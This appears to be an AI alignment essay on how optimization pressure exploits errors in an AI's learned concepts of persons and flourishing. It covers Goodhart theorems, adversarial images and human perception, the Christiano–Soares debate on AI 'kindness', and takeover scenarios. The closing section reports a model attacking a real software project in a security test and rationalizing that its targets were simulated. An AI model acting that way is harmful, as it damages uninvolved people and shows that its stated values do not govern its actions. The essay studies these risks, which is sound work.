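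This is because a high score can come from true value, error, or both. If both follow bell curves, a score of 6.9 that splits evenly between them is about 140,000 times as probable as one that is all error, because each further step from the average is much rarer than the last. If the error has heavy tails instead, the largest error among a million plans is usually several hundred, while the largest true value is about 5, so the plan with the largest error nearly always scores highest, whatever its true value.

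Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. Instead of picking the best plan, they considered all plans with a score of at least *t* and let *t* rise. If the error is independent of the true value and its tail shrinks faster than any exponential, and if the true value has no upper limit, then

*E[V | V + X > t] → ∞*

If the error has a heavy tail and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter, then

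*E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V]*

which is the value of an average plan. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* adds a more hopeful case. If the true value has much heavier tails than the error, hard selection finds excellent plans, because a very high score is then most likely to come from a very good plan.

These theorems also cover an agent that doesn't maximize. Kwa and colleagues note that choosing at random among all plans above some threshold could describe an agent that accepts anything good enough. Such an agent will mostly choose ordinary plans if the threshold is low, but it runs into the same errors as a maximizer if the threshold is very high. Another proposal is to pick at random from the best 1% of the plans that people would ordinarily make. This can make any kind of bad plan at most 100 times as common, so a disaster that would ordinarily come up once in a billion plans comes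 up at most once in ten million. Turner objects that someone has to decide which plans count as ordinary, and that there may be no good choice for an ambitious goal.

Kwa and colleagues tested a reward model for heavy tails by having it score 16,000 texts that a chatbot had written. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors have light tails too. They also point out that a score with an upper limit can't have heavy tails, which would apply to a classifier's probability. But when many options score almost 1, the result depends on what share of them people would accept, and the theorems don't address that.

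### When the errors depend on the plan

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this model. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects to it with an example close to Hibbard's: a smile on a human-looking face is ordinarily a sign of a happy human, but it would stop being one in a world with far more imitation humans than real ones. The error would then depend on the kind of world a plan creates, so it wouldn't behave like random noise. The essay itself says that independence fails in real life, partly because ambitious plans are harder to evaluate and more likely to have large effects.

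Choosing by the score never does worse on average than choosing at random if value and error are independent, but it can do much worse if they aren't. Suppose that 1,000 of a million plans fill a city with smiling mannequins, and that each of these has a true value of −5 but a score of 8. The best of the other plans scores about 6.9, so an agent that considers all million plans chooses the mannequins. An agent that considers only 100 plans drawn at random has a 90% chance of seeing no mannequin plans, in which case it chooses a plan worth about 1.8. The two agents have the same concept and motive, and differ only in how many plans they consider.

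The mannequins are an extreme error, which a search will find if it pushes far enough toward high scores. A search finds an adversarial error only if something aims at it. Suppose only one plan in 10²⁰ contains a certain flaw. An agent that draws a million plans at random has about a 1 in 10¹⁴ chance of seeing such a plan, but someone who knows how the agent scores plans might construct one in an afternoon. If all the errors in an AI's concept of a person were like this, and the AI did not want to construct them, Turner would have little to worry about.

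Fooling images are hard to place in this scheme. They seem adversarial because nobody would find one by looking through random photographs, but the search that produces them knows nothing about the classifier's weak spots except the slope of its score. An AI that improved its plans by following such slopes could find similar errors without trying to fool itself, though this would be less likely if it chose among realistic suggestions instead.

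Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give some idea of how much the aiming matters. They searched for images that two of four classifiers, all resistant to small alterations, would label differently with high confidence, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. They adjusted the inputs of an image generator instead of the pixels, which kept the images fairly natural. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for some of the 1,008 images.

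On the images made with it, each classifier matched an individual person's choice about 50% of the time, while the majority of other people matched that person's choice about 86% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers used to make each image always disagree, so exactly one of them matches any given answer. Still, none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others. A fairer test used 17 robust classifiers that had played no part in making the images. They matched people 67.3% of the time, and people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The images were therefore hardest for the classifiers that the search had targeted, but some of the disagreement with people also appeared in classifiers it had not targeted, and adversarial training had not removed it.

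### Monkeys, faces and friends

People care about other people without searching for a strange maximum, even though parts of their brains have strange maxima. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) recorded from neurons in monkeys' brains that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. During the recordings, a program repeatedly altered a set of images to make the neuron fire faster. One neuron fired 26 times per second above its background rate for human faces and 64 times per second above it for the images that the program evolved.

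When people described that neuron's image in one word, 19% said "face" and 16% said "monkey". Across the 39 images evolved for face neurons, only 4% of the answers were "face", and 14% were "monkey", the most common answer. The image generator was able to draw faces, since people mostly answered with words like "face", "man" and "woman" when the researchers used it to imitate photographs of faces. The evolved images didn't look much like faces, but they excited the neurons about as strongly as real faces did.

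A single neuron is only a small part of what a monkey knows about faces, so this resembles maximizing one internal feature of a language model more than maximizing a whole concept. Other experiments test people's judgments directly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. One version had faint changes that made neural networks more likely to see a cat. People could look as long as they liked, and they chose that version about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. An earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reported only weak agreement between people and networks on adversarial images, and the agreement dropped to near chance after the researchers controlled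 for the choice of images and labels.

Larger changes can have a much stronger effect. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to alter photographs of animals. If spread evenly, the largest changes they tested would move each pixel value by about 8% of its range. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories. About 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When a picture was altered toward a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference. Changes of the same size made with ordinary networks had almost no effect.

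These people may not have been making a mistake. The altered pictures contained visible features of the new animal, so someone who called an altered dog a bird was at least responding to something in the picture. But the experiments show that some small changes to a picture can change how people categorize it, which weakens any argument that relies on human concepts being robust and machine concepts being fragile.

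Still, people don't treat images that excite their face neurons as friends. Turner can easily explain this, since people value the friend and know that a picture can't do what a friend does. But people have also had little ability to find such images. Finding the ones that excited the monkeys' neurons took electrodes and a program that tested one image after another. An AI might be able to read its own weights and run such a search in seconds, so human behavior is only weak evidence about what the AI would do.

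### Giant eggs and sweeteners

Some artificial stimuli do attract animals and people more strongly than the real thing. The biologist Niko Tinbergen described how an oystercatcher, a shorebird, would try to sit on an artificial egg far larger than its own and neglect the real one. Preferring larger eggs normally does the bird no harm, because no egg in its nest is that large. But the preference has no upper limit, so the bird doesn't reject the giant egg.

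Sucralose, a common sweetener, is several hundred times as sweet as sugar and provides practically no energy. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness that led their ancestors to ripe fruit, and sucralose satisfies that taste without the food. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with ice cream. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, takes their point to be about new technology, since nobody could have predicted the details of human taste from the food available before people could make ice cream.

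The sweetener is a better example than the bird for the dispute between Turner and Byrnes, because the bird may be mistaken about the egg, while people who drink diet soda know it contains sweetener and like the taste anyway. If a designer, rather than evolution, had given people a taste for sweetness to make them seek energy, that designer would consider diet soda a loophole. The person drinking it considers it a pleasant drink without the calories. An AI could regard its mannequins as the drinker regards the soda.

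These examples are also limited as evidence, because they involve appetites that respond to a few simple cues, such as size or sweetness. A friendship depends on shared history and on what the friend will do next, so a substitute would have to reproduce much more. People can also notice that a stimulus has too much power over them and keep it out of the house, as Turner would expect. But in each example, someone else searched for the stimulus. An experimenter made the egg, and companies keep selling whatever people buy most, so a person can encounter the strongest stimulus without looking for it.

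Such searches may soon target individual people. In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study on subtle changes to photographs, said that he sometimes loses two hours to Twitter, where a simple algorithm only rearranges existing posts. He doubted that he could resist video and audio generated for his own brain from his online history. The study shows that a search against an artificial network can find changes to images that also influence people, though the effect was far from mind control. At the smallest size tested, the changes shifted people's choices by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

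### Picking a cat from a set of pictures

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that much of what people need from AI doesn't involve maximizing a concept. He compares two tasks. In one, an AI identifies which pictures in a set contain cats and chooses one of them. In the other, it identifies which possible actions fit its instructions and chooses one of them. Image classifiers do the first task well enough for practical use, including on new kinds of pictures, although an attacker can exploit oddities in their concept of a cat. Making the most cat-like image possible would require a much better concept. Carlsmith sees no reason in principle why choosing an action that fits instructions should be very different from choosing a picture that contains a cat.

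Carlsmith gives the example of an AI motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Such an AI could still be safe if the two concepts also agreed in the dangerous situations it actually met. Two honest people may also disagree about far-fetched cases, and we would still trust both of them in most new situations. Carlsmith thinks an honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action possible.

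Those other reasons can still favor plans that the filter wrongly accepts. Suppose that an AI considers a million ways to make money, 10,000 of which are dishonest, and that its concept of honesty wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the dishonest ones. Ten dishonest plans get through. If the AI picks at random from all the plans that pass, the chance of a dishonest one is about 1 in 99,000. If it picks the most profitable plan, and dishonesty pays, it will probably choose one of the ten. The AI would then be acting on an error in its concept of honesty because it searched for profit, even though it never tried to maximize that concept.

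Carlsmith warns that an AI that won't lie may find a plan that is just as harmful and technically contains no lies. This could happen even if the AI's concept of lying were exactly the human one, because the plan wouldn't count as lying under that concept either. His remedies include limiting the AI's opportunities to do harm and giving it several strong reasons to refuse. He thinks they could work for AIs of intermediate ability, but he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on systems that are smarter than people and have strange motives.

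He also concedes that if an AI has long-term goals that are not exactly right and optimizes the world for them extremely hard, the result would be roughly worthless by human standards. He doesn't think anyone has worked out the reasons for this rigorously, and he notes that the usual reasons would also apply to small differences between people. He therefore proposes that we avoid building such an AI and instead build one that follows instructions and refuses to seize power.

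Soares's argument is about an AI that has already gained control of the future, the kind Carlsmith wants to avoid. The cat-picture comparison gives a reason to hope that an AI will never gain that control, but little reassurance about what an AI that had it would do with its concept of a person.

Even then, it's unclear which search the AI would run. Carlsmith reports that when people ask current image generators for a maximally cat-like image, they get quite reasonable cats. He leans toward gradient search as the better test, because a system may not know what would score highest, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them. Prompting an image generator draws on what it has learned about cats and about requests for pictures of them, while gradient search depends only on a classifier's score. An AI that planned by imagining a good future and working toward it would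 be closer to the image generator. One that kept adjusting its plans as long as the score went up would be closer to gradient search, and more computing power would let it continue longer.

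## What "person" and "flourishing" leave open

Even if nobody could trick an AI into misapplying its concept of a person, the AI could still fill the future with things that people would reject, as with the mannequins, because its concept might cover those things. More true information would correct a misperception, such as mistaking a wax figure for a man, but in this case the people who object can't point to any fact that the AI got wrong.

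### Borderline people

People could agree that a program computes everything a particular woman's brain would compute, remembers her childhood, tells her jokes and prefers not to be switched off, and still disagree about whether it is a person. It is a person if a person is a certain organization of memories and preferences, but not if a person is a living animal. Whether it is the same person as the woman is a separate question. Soares has remarked that most people he meets doubt that such a copy would be them. He thinks most people would call it death if machines destroyed their bodies and later ran stored copies of their brains.

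A different problem can arise even when an AI measures resemblance correctly. Suppose that an AI likes humans but dislikes some of their traits, so it alters a man one trait at a time. It removes his boredom, then his temper, then his wish to be left alone, and each edit leaves him 99% like the version before. After 100 edits he is about 37% like the original (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If the AI compares each version with the one before, it never finds a reason to stop. If it compares each version with the original and requires a resemblance of at least 70%, it stops after 35 edits.

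People would probably want the comparison with the original here, but they don't require it in ordinary life. We count a man of 80 as the same person he was at three, even though the two have little in common, because each stage of his life developed from the one before. An AI that learned from ordinary lives would have some reason to accept the chain of edits.

The hardest case is a mind that has only what the concept of a person requires. If a person needs a memory, a language and some preferences, then a mind with one day of memories, a few hundred words and a single wish might qualify. Nobody has had to decide how little is enough for a whole population, because anyone with a human body ordinarily has far more. When people do set a minimum, they deliberately set it low, counting newborn babies and patients with severe dementia as persons in order to protect them. Although a low threshold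 suits an AI that is deciding whom to protect, it is bad for deciding what to make, because the AI could make minimal minds and count them as persons.

### A small budget

A weak preference makes the stripped mind more likely than the concept maximum. Let *R* be all of an AI's resources and *b* the part it spends on humans. Suppose that it chooses *b* to maximize

*w g(b) + f(R − b)*

Here *w* is the weight of its preference about humans, *g(b)* measures how well *b* satisfies that preference, and *f* is the value of using the rest for everything else it wants. Suppose also that *g* is 0 when *b* is below *c* and 1 otherwise, where *c* is the smallest amount of resources that any satisfier requires. Using more than *c* adds nothing to the first term and reduces the second. The AI therefore devotes either exactly *c* or nothing to the preference, and it devotes *c* only if *w* is greater than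 *f(R) − f(R − c)*. When *w* is tiny, the AI will act on the preference only if it can satisfy it with very few resources.

The concept maximum would matter more if *g* kept rising as the AI spent more on each person. Even then, the AI would stop spending on people once another unit of resources did more for its other aims, which would happen early if *w* were small.

A small share could still be enough for everyone to live well, though. A billionth of the Sun's output is about twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Divided among eight billion people, it comes to more than 40 million watts each. Suppose that a comfortable human life takes 10,000 watts and a stripped-down mind takes 1 (both figures are invented). If the AI has set the billionth aside for the people who now exist, it has thousands of times the power needed to keep them all comfortable. If it wants as many persons as possible,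 it can run 10,000 stripped-down minds on the power that one comfortable human needs. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the AI's preference is for the people who now exist or for persons in general.

### Seven ways to give people what they want

Even a preference for the actual people leaves open what to do for them. On the *If Anyone Builds It* companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares give seven readings of "free people getting what they want" that an AI might act on, as examples and not as predictions. The last column of the table below sorts the readings by kind of failure.

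| What the AI does | How it goes wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Grants any wish, within a small budget | Someone wishes for humanity's destruction | Underspecified: whose wish wins |
| Separates people, then grants their wishes | All but the most cautious ruin their minds or lives | Underspecified: passing or considered wishes |
| Builds a small world that fulfills every apparent preference | It fulfills spite and vengeance too | Underspecified: which wants count |
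| Governs by the values of the 2020s | Humanity grows wiser and the values don't change | Underspecified: wants at what time |
| Lets humanity develop, but steers how | People become what the AI prefers | Conflict with another preference |
| Counts nearly all life forms equally as people | It builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals | Underspecified: who is a person |
| Digitizes everyone's brain to save matter, then leaves people alone | Whoever masters the simulation first rules it for good | Conflict over resources, and an underspecified "free" |

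None of the seven requires the AI to misperceive anything. The nematodes come closest, because an AI might wrongly believe that a worm has hopes. But it could also know exactly what the worm's few hundred neurons do and still count it. The AI that grants the fatal wish may also foresee the result.

Seven bad readings don't show that most readings are bad, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no way to count all the possible readings. A capable AI would also know that hardly anyone who talks about "people" means worms. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that humanity could one day build an AI that aims at whatever people mean, so that nobody would have to list every human desire. They object that current training methods are too crude to instill that aim, and that the AI would also have to interpret "what people mean" correctly.

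Each of the seven futures fits something that "person" and "flourishing" could mean, and someone could make a case for most of them. They differ in this way from the static that a classifier labels a cat, which has nothing in it that a person would defend as a cat. The classifier experiments are therefore not evidence for this kind of failure, and better classifiers wouldn't be evidence against it. After adversarial training, a search for "dog" can produce a recognizable dog instead of static, but nothing similar would settle whether an AI should fulfill the wishes people have today or the ones they would have after a century of thought.

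The analogy still supports one general point, that training doesn't settle most of what a concept covers. An ordinary classifier applies its label to a vast number of images that no one would accept as examples. People would agree about nearly all of these if asked, so more labels could in principle correct the classifier. But people would disagree about the simulated woman, and more labels would only record that disagreement.

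### A trace of kindness

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares make the target sound much smaller than it is. In an online exchange with Soares, he used "kindness" to mean caring, at least slightly, about the preferences of whatever weak agents exist, and measured it by the share of resources an agent would spend on them. He argued that people have some of this kindness because they care a little about actual cows getting what the cows want. If people only enjoyed the look of cows, better cow-shaped objects would satisfy them. He thought humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on such creatures.

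Christiano then asked why an AI should have less than a trillionth. If it has many unrelated preferences, it has many chances to pick up a kind one. With three million independent preferences, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being kind, it has about a 95% chance of having at least one kind preference. The argument is weakest in assuming independence, since all the preferences would come from the same training. Christiano also granted that training continues after an AI becomes smart, whereas evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were less intelligent. If kindness reduced performance in training, further training could remove it. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

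Soares replied that people aren't kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same five dollars could help the fish grow into beings who understand friendship. An AI might likewise prefer to use the same resources for something slightly different from giving humans what they want. He also asked what it would mean to satisfy a baby's preferences, and whether the baby would ever grow up. He accepted that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on existing people in precisely the right way, they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future.

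Christiano thought "precisely the right way" was misleading. He argued that if ordinary people try to help some creatures and the creatures hate it, the people try something else. That requires respect for the creatures' autonomy, but not a complete theory of what they would want after ideal reflection. Soares answered that the creatures might approve of every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, as the man with 100 edits might.

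Christiano's point rules out some of the seven readings. An AI that asked people first, and stopped when they objected, wouldn't digitize everyone or replace human society with a paradise for worms. It might still grant ruinous wishes, because people would ask for them, and it could still steer people gradually with their consent. Another participant suggested that an agent unsure how to help others could leave them alone. That would avoid many of these dangers, though leaving them alone would have to include keeping them safe from whatever else the agent was doing.

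The exchange made Soares a little more open to the possibility that an AI would keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them. He thought the argument might support a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 for that outcome, but he didn't find this comforting.

Oliver Habryka, who also took part, doubted that "kindness" would survive much thought or power. He compared it to the idea that a continuous stream of consciousness matters, which becomes unclear once people can copy themselves and change their memories. The idea of giving everyone an equal say becomes unclear in the same way. Suppose a town of 1,000 people decides things by vote, and one resident makes 10,000 copies of herself. She and her copies have 91% of the votes if each mind gets one, but only 0.1% between them if each person born gets one. The two rules gave the same result in every earlier election, so an AI couldn't learn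 from those elections which rule people meant.

Habryka expected that he might eventually stop giving special weight to beings alive in 2022. He compared this to how people once cared about gods in the sky but no longer think in those terms. An AI might direct its kindness at an idealized human that few of us would recognize. For a language model, this might be a mind better suited to producing internet text. Christiano didn't believe that people would, on reflection, give up 99% of their kindness to existing beings, and he expected most people to find the idea implausible. Another commenter bet that even highly optimized humans would still be people in the ways that matter.

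These are guesses about reflection that nobody has carried out. Habryka's argument does show that an AI could start with our concept and lose it by thinking carefully. But the same argument applies to people, and he said he might disagree with other humans about where such reflection should end.

### Judging faces and judging futures

Grace had answered the fragility argument by pointing out that networks learn faces very well. Ege Erdil was less worried about AI than she was, but he thought her comparison failed. He discussed it with Ronny Fernandez, who liked her essay and later credited Erdil with the distinction they arrived at. People can judge almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a face, but not whether a future is good.

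A plan can look good to everyone who examines it and still be terrible, like the fake tree that people would call a tree. This problem may arise constantly for futures. It hardly arises for pictures of faces, because a picture that looks like a face to everyone who examines it is all the generator was meant to produce.

More labels help only with errors that raters make independently. If each of 11 raters is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 99% of the time. If they all get the same fifth of the questions wrong, the majority is right only 80% of the time, however many raters there are. Mistakes about good futures are likely to be shared, because no one has lived in those futures.

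Erdil also raised the harm that errors can cause. He guessed that one or two in a million of the generated portraits would look very unrealistic. Those errors are harmless, since someone can notice a bad portrait and retrain the network. But an AI with great power might make a single mistake that nobody can undo, and good average performance is weak evidence of how much damage its worst decision would do.

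He objected, too, to Grace's idea of a gap between human and AI values that shrinks with more data, because he didn't see how one number could describe it. Fernandez proposed one. Let *U* be your own values, *V* someone else's, and *x_U* and *x_V* the futures that each would choose with unlimited power. The gap is then

*U(x_U) − U(x_V)*

Erdil expected this gap to be very large even between himself and Fernandez, and Fernandez agreed. If they are right, the formula supports Erdil's claim that small differences in values can have huge effects. But a large gap would then be weaker evidence that an AI's values are alien, since two friendly people talking about AI would have one too.

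### Happiness and the good life

How people judge a life also depends partly on what they approve of. In *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)*, Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe (2011) described a woman called Maria to several groups. One group read that she had a loving family, close friends and meaningful projects. Another read that she was vapid, with no real friends and no goals beyond parties and social status. Both groups read that she enjoyed her days and wouldn't rather do anything else with her life. The second group was significantly less willing to call her happy.

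Other groups read that Maria felt terrible all the time and considered her life a failure. People called her unhappy whether her life was admirable or shallow, with no significant difference between the two. Phillips and colleagues concluded that "unhappy" just describes a state of mind, while "happy" also involves a judgment of the person's life. They found a similar contrast between "lust" and "love". In passages they collected from the internet, writers who said that someone "values" a thing seemed to think it was good themselves in 93% of cases, compared with 40% when they said that someone "thinks" it is good.

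*The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* describes an earlier study by Sven Nyholm in which people judged a hypothetical man who often finds his work upsetting but feels deep fulfillment because he believes in the cause. They called him happy if the work was morally good but not if it was bad, though his feelings were the same in both versions.

Kneer and Haybron (2023), in *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, told people about characters who wronged members of another group with their own society's approval. For a large majority of participants, bad character strongly reduced agreement that someone had a good life but did not affect whether they called that person happy. So judgments of happiness may depend less on morality than Phillips and colleagues thought, at least in such cases. But "flourishing" is closer in meaning to "a good life", so judgments of flourishing probably still depend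 on morality.

An AI can learn to predict these verdicts, but it can't work out which lives really count as "flourishing" by measuring people's states of mind more accurately. Two raters with the same facts about Maria can give different labels because they disagree about the value of parties. Training on the average of their labels would give the AI a compromise between their values that both might reject.

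Philosophers have argued about a more extreme case since Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people any experience they want while they float in a tank. He expected nearly everyone to refuse to plug in for life, and took this as evidence that pleasure isn't all that matters. For an AI with a small budget, such a tank could be the cheapest satisfier of "flourishing". Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, compares surveys by Dan Weijers and Felipe De Brigard with his own:

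| Survey | The choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original offer | 16% |
| Weijers | For a stranger: the machine, or a much less enjoyable real life | 54.5% |
| De Brigard | You already live in a machine, and in reality you would be in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | You already live in a machine, and in reality you would be a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
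| Rowland | For a stranger: the machine, or an equally enjoyable real life | 10% |

Weijers thought that asking people to choose for a stranger removed biases such as attachment to one's present life, and that the results no longer counted against the view that only pleasure matters. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that this attachment and a dislike of risk may explain why people refuse the machine. Rowland replies that the machine in Weijers's survey was also far more enjoyable than reality. When Rowland made the two lives equally enjoyable, 73 of 81 people chose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

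Rowland's result is good evidence that most people care about reality for its own sake. It doesn't show how much they care, because even a slight preference for reality would determine their choice when everything else is equal. The other surveys suggest that many people would give up reality for enough pleasure. Whether an AI put people in tanks might therefore depend on which of these surveys it learned about flourishing from. Byrnes's plan to attach value to "human flourishing" would give an AI whatever mixture of such judgments its training had left in the concept.

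### Knowing what a person is and acting on it

Even the right concept might not affect what an AI does. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on simulated replays of an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a security test (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, uninvolved person did not lower its attack rate, though when asked separately it often said that attacking would harm a real person.

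The model could therefore apply the concept of a real person correctly when answering a question, but its answer didn't control its behavior. It may have reasoned differently while working on the task. It often claimed on poor grounds that its targets were part of a simulation, and often didn't consider harm at all. If it believed the targets were simulated, it misperceived them in a way that served the task, despite the evidence it already had.

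This makes asking an AI questions a poor test of its values. Even if an AI classified the simulated woman, the edited man and the nematodes exactly as we would, its answers would be weak evidence about which it would choose to create.
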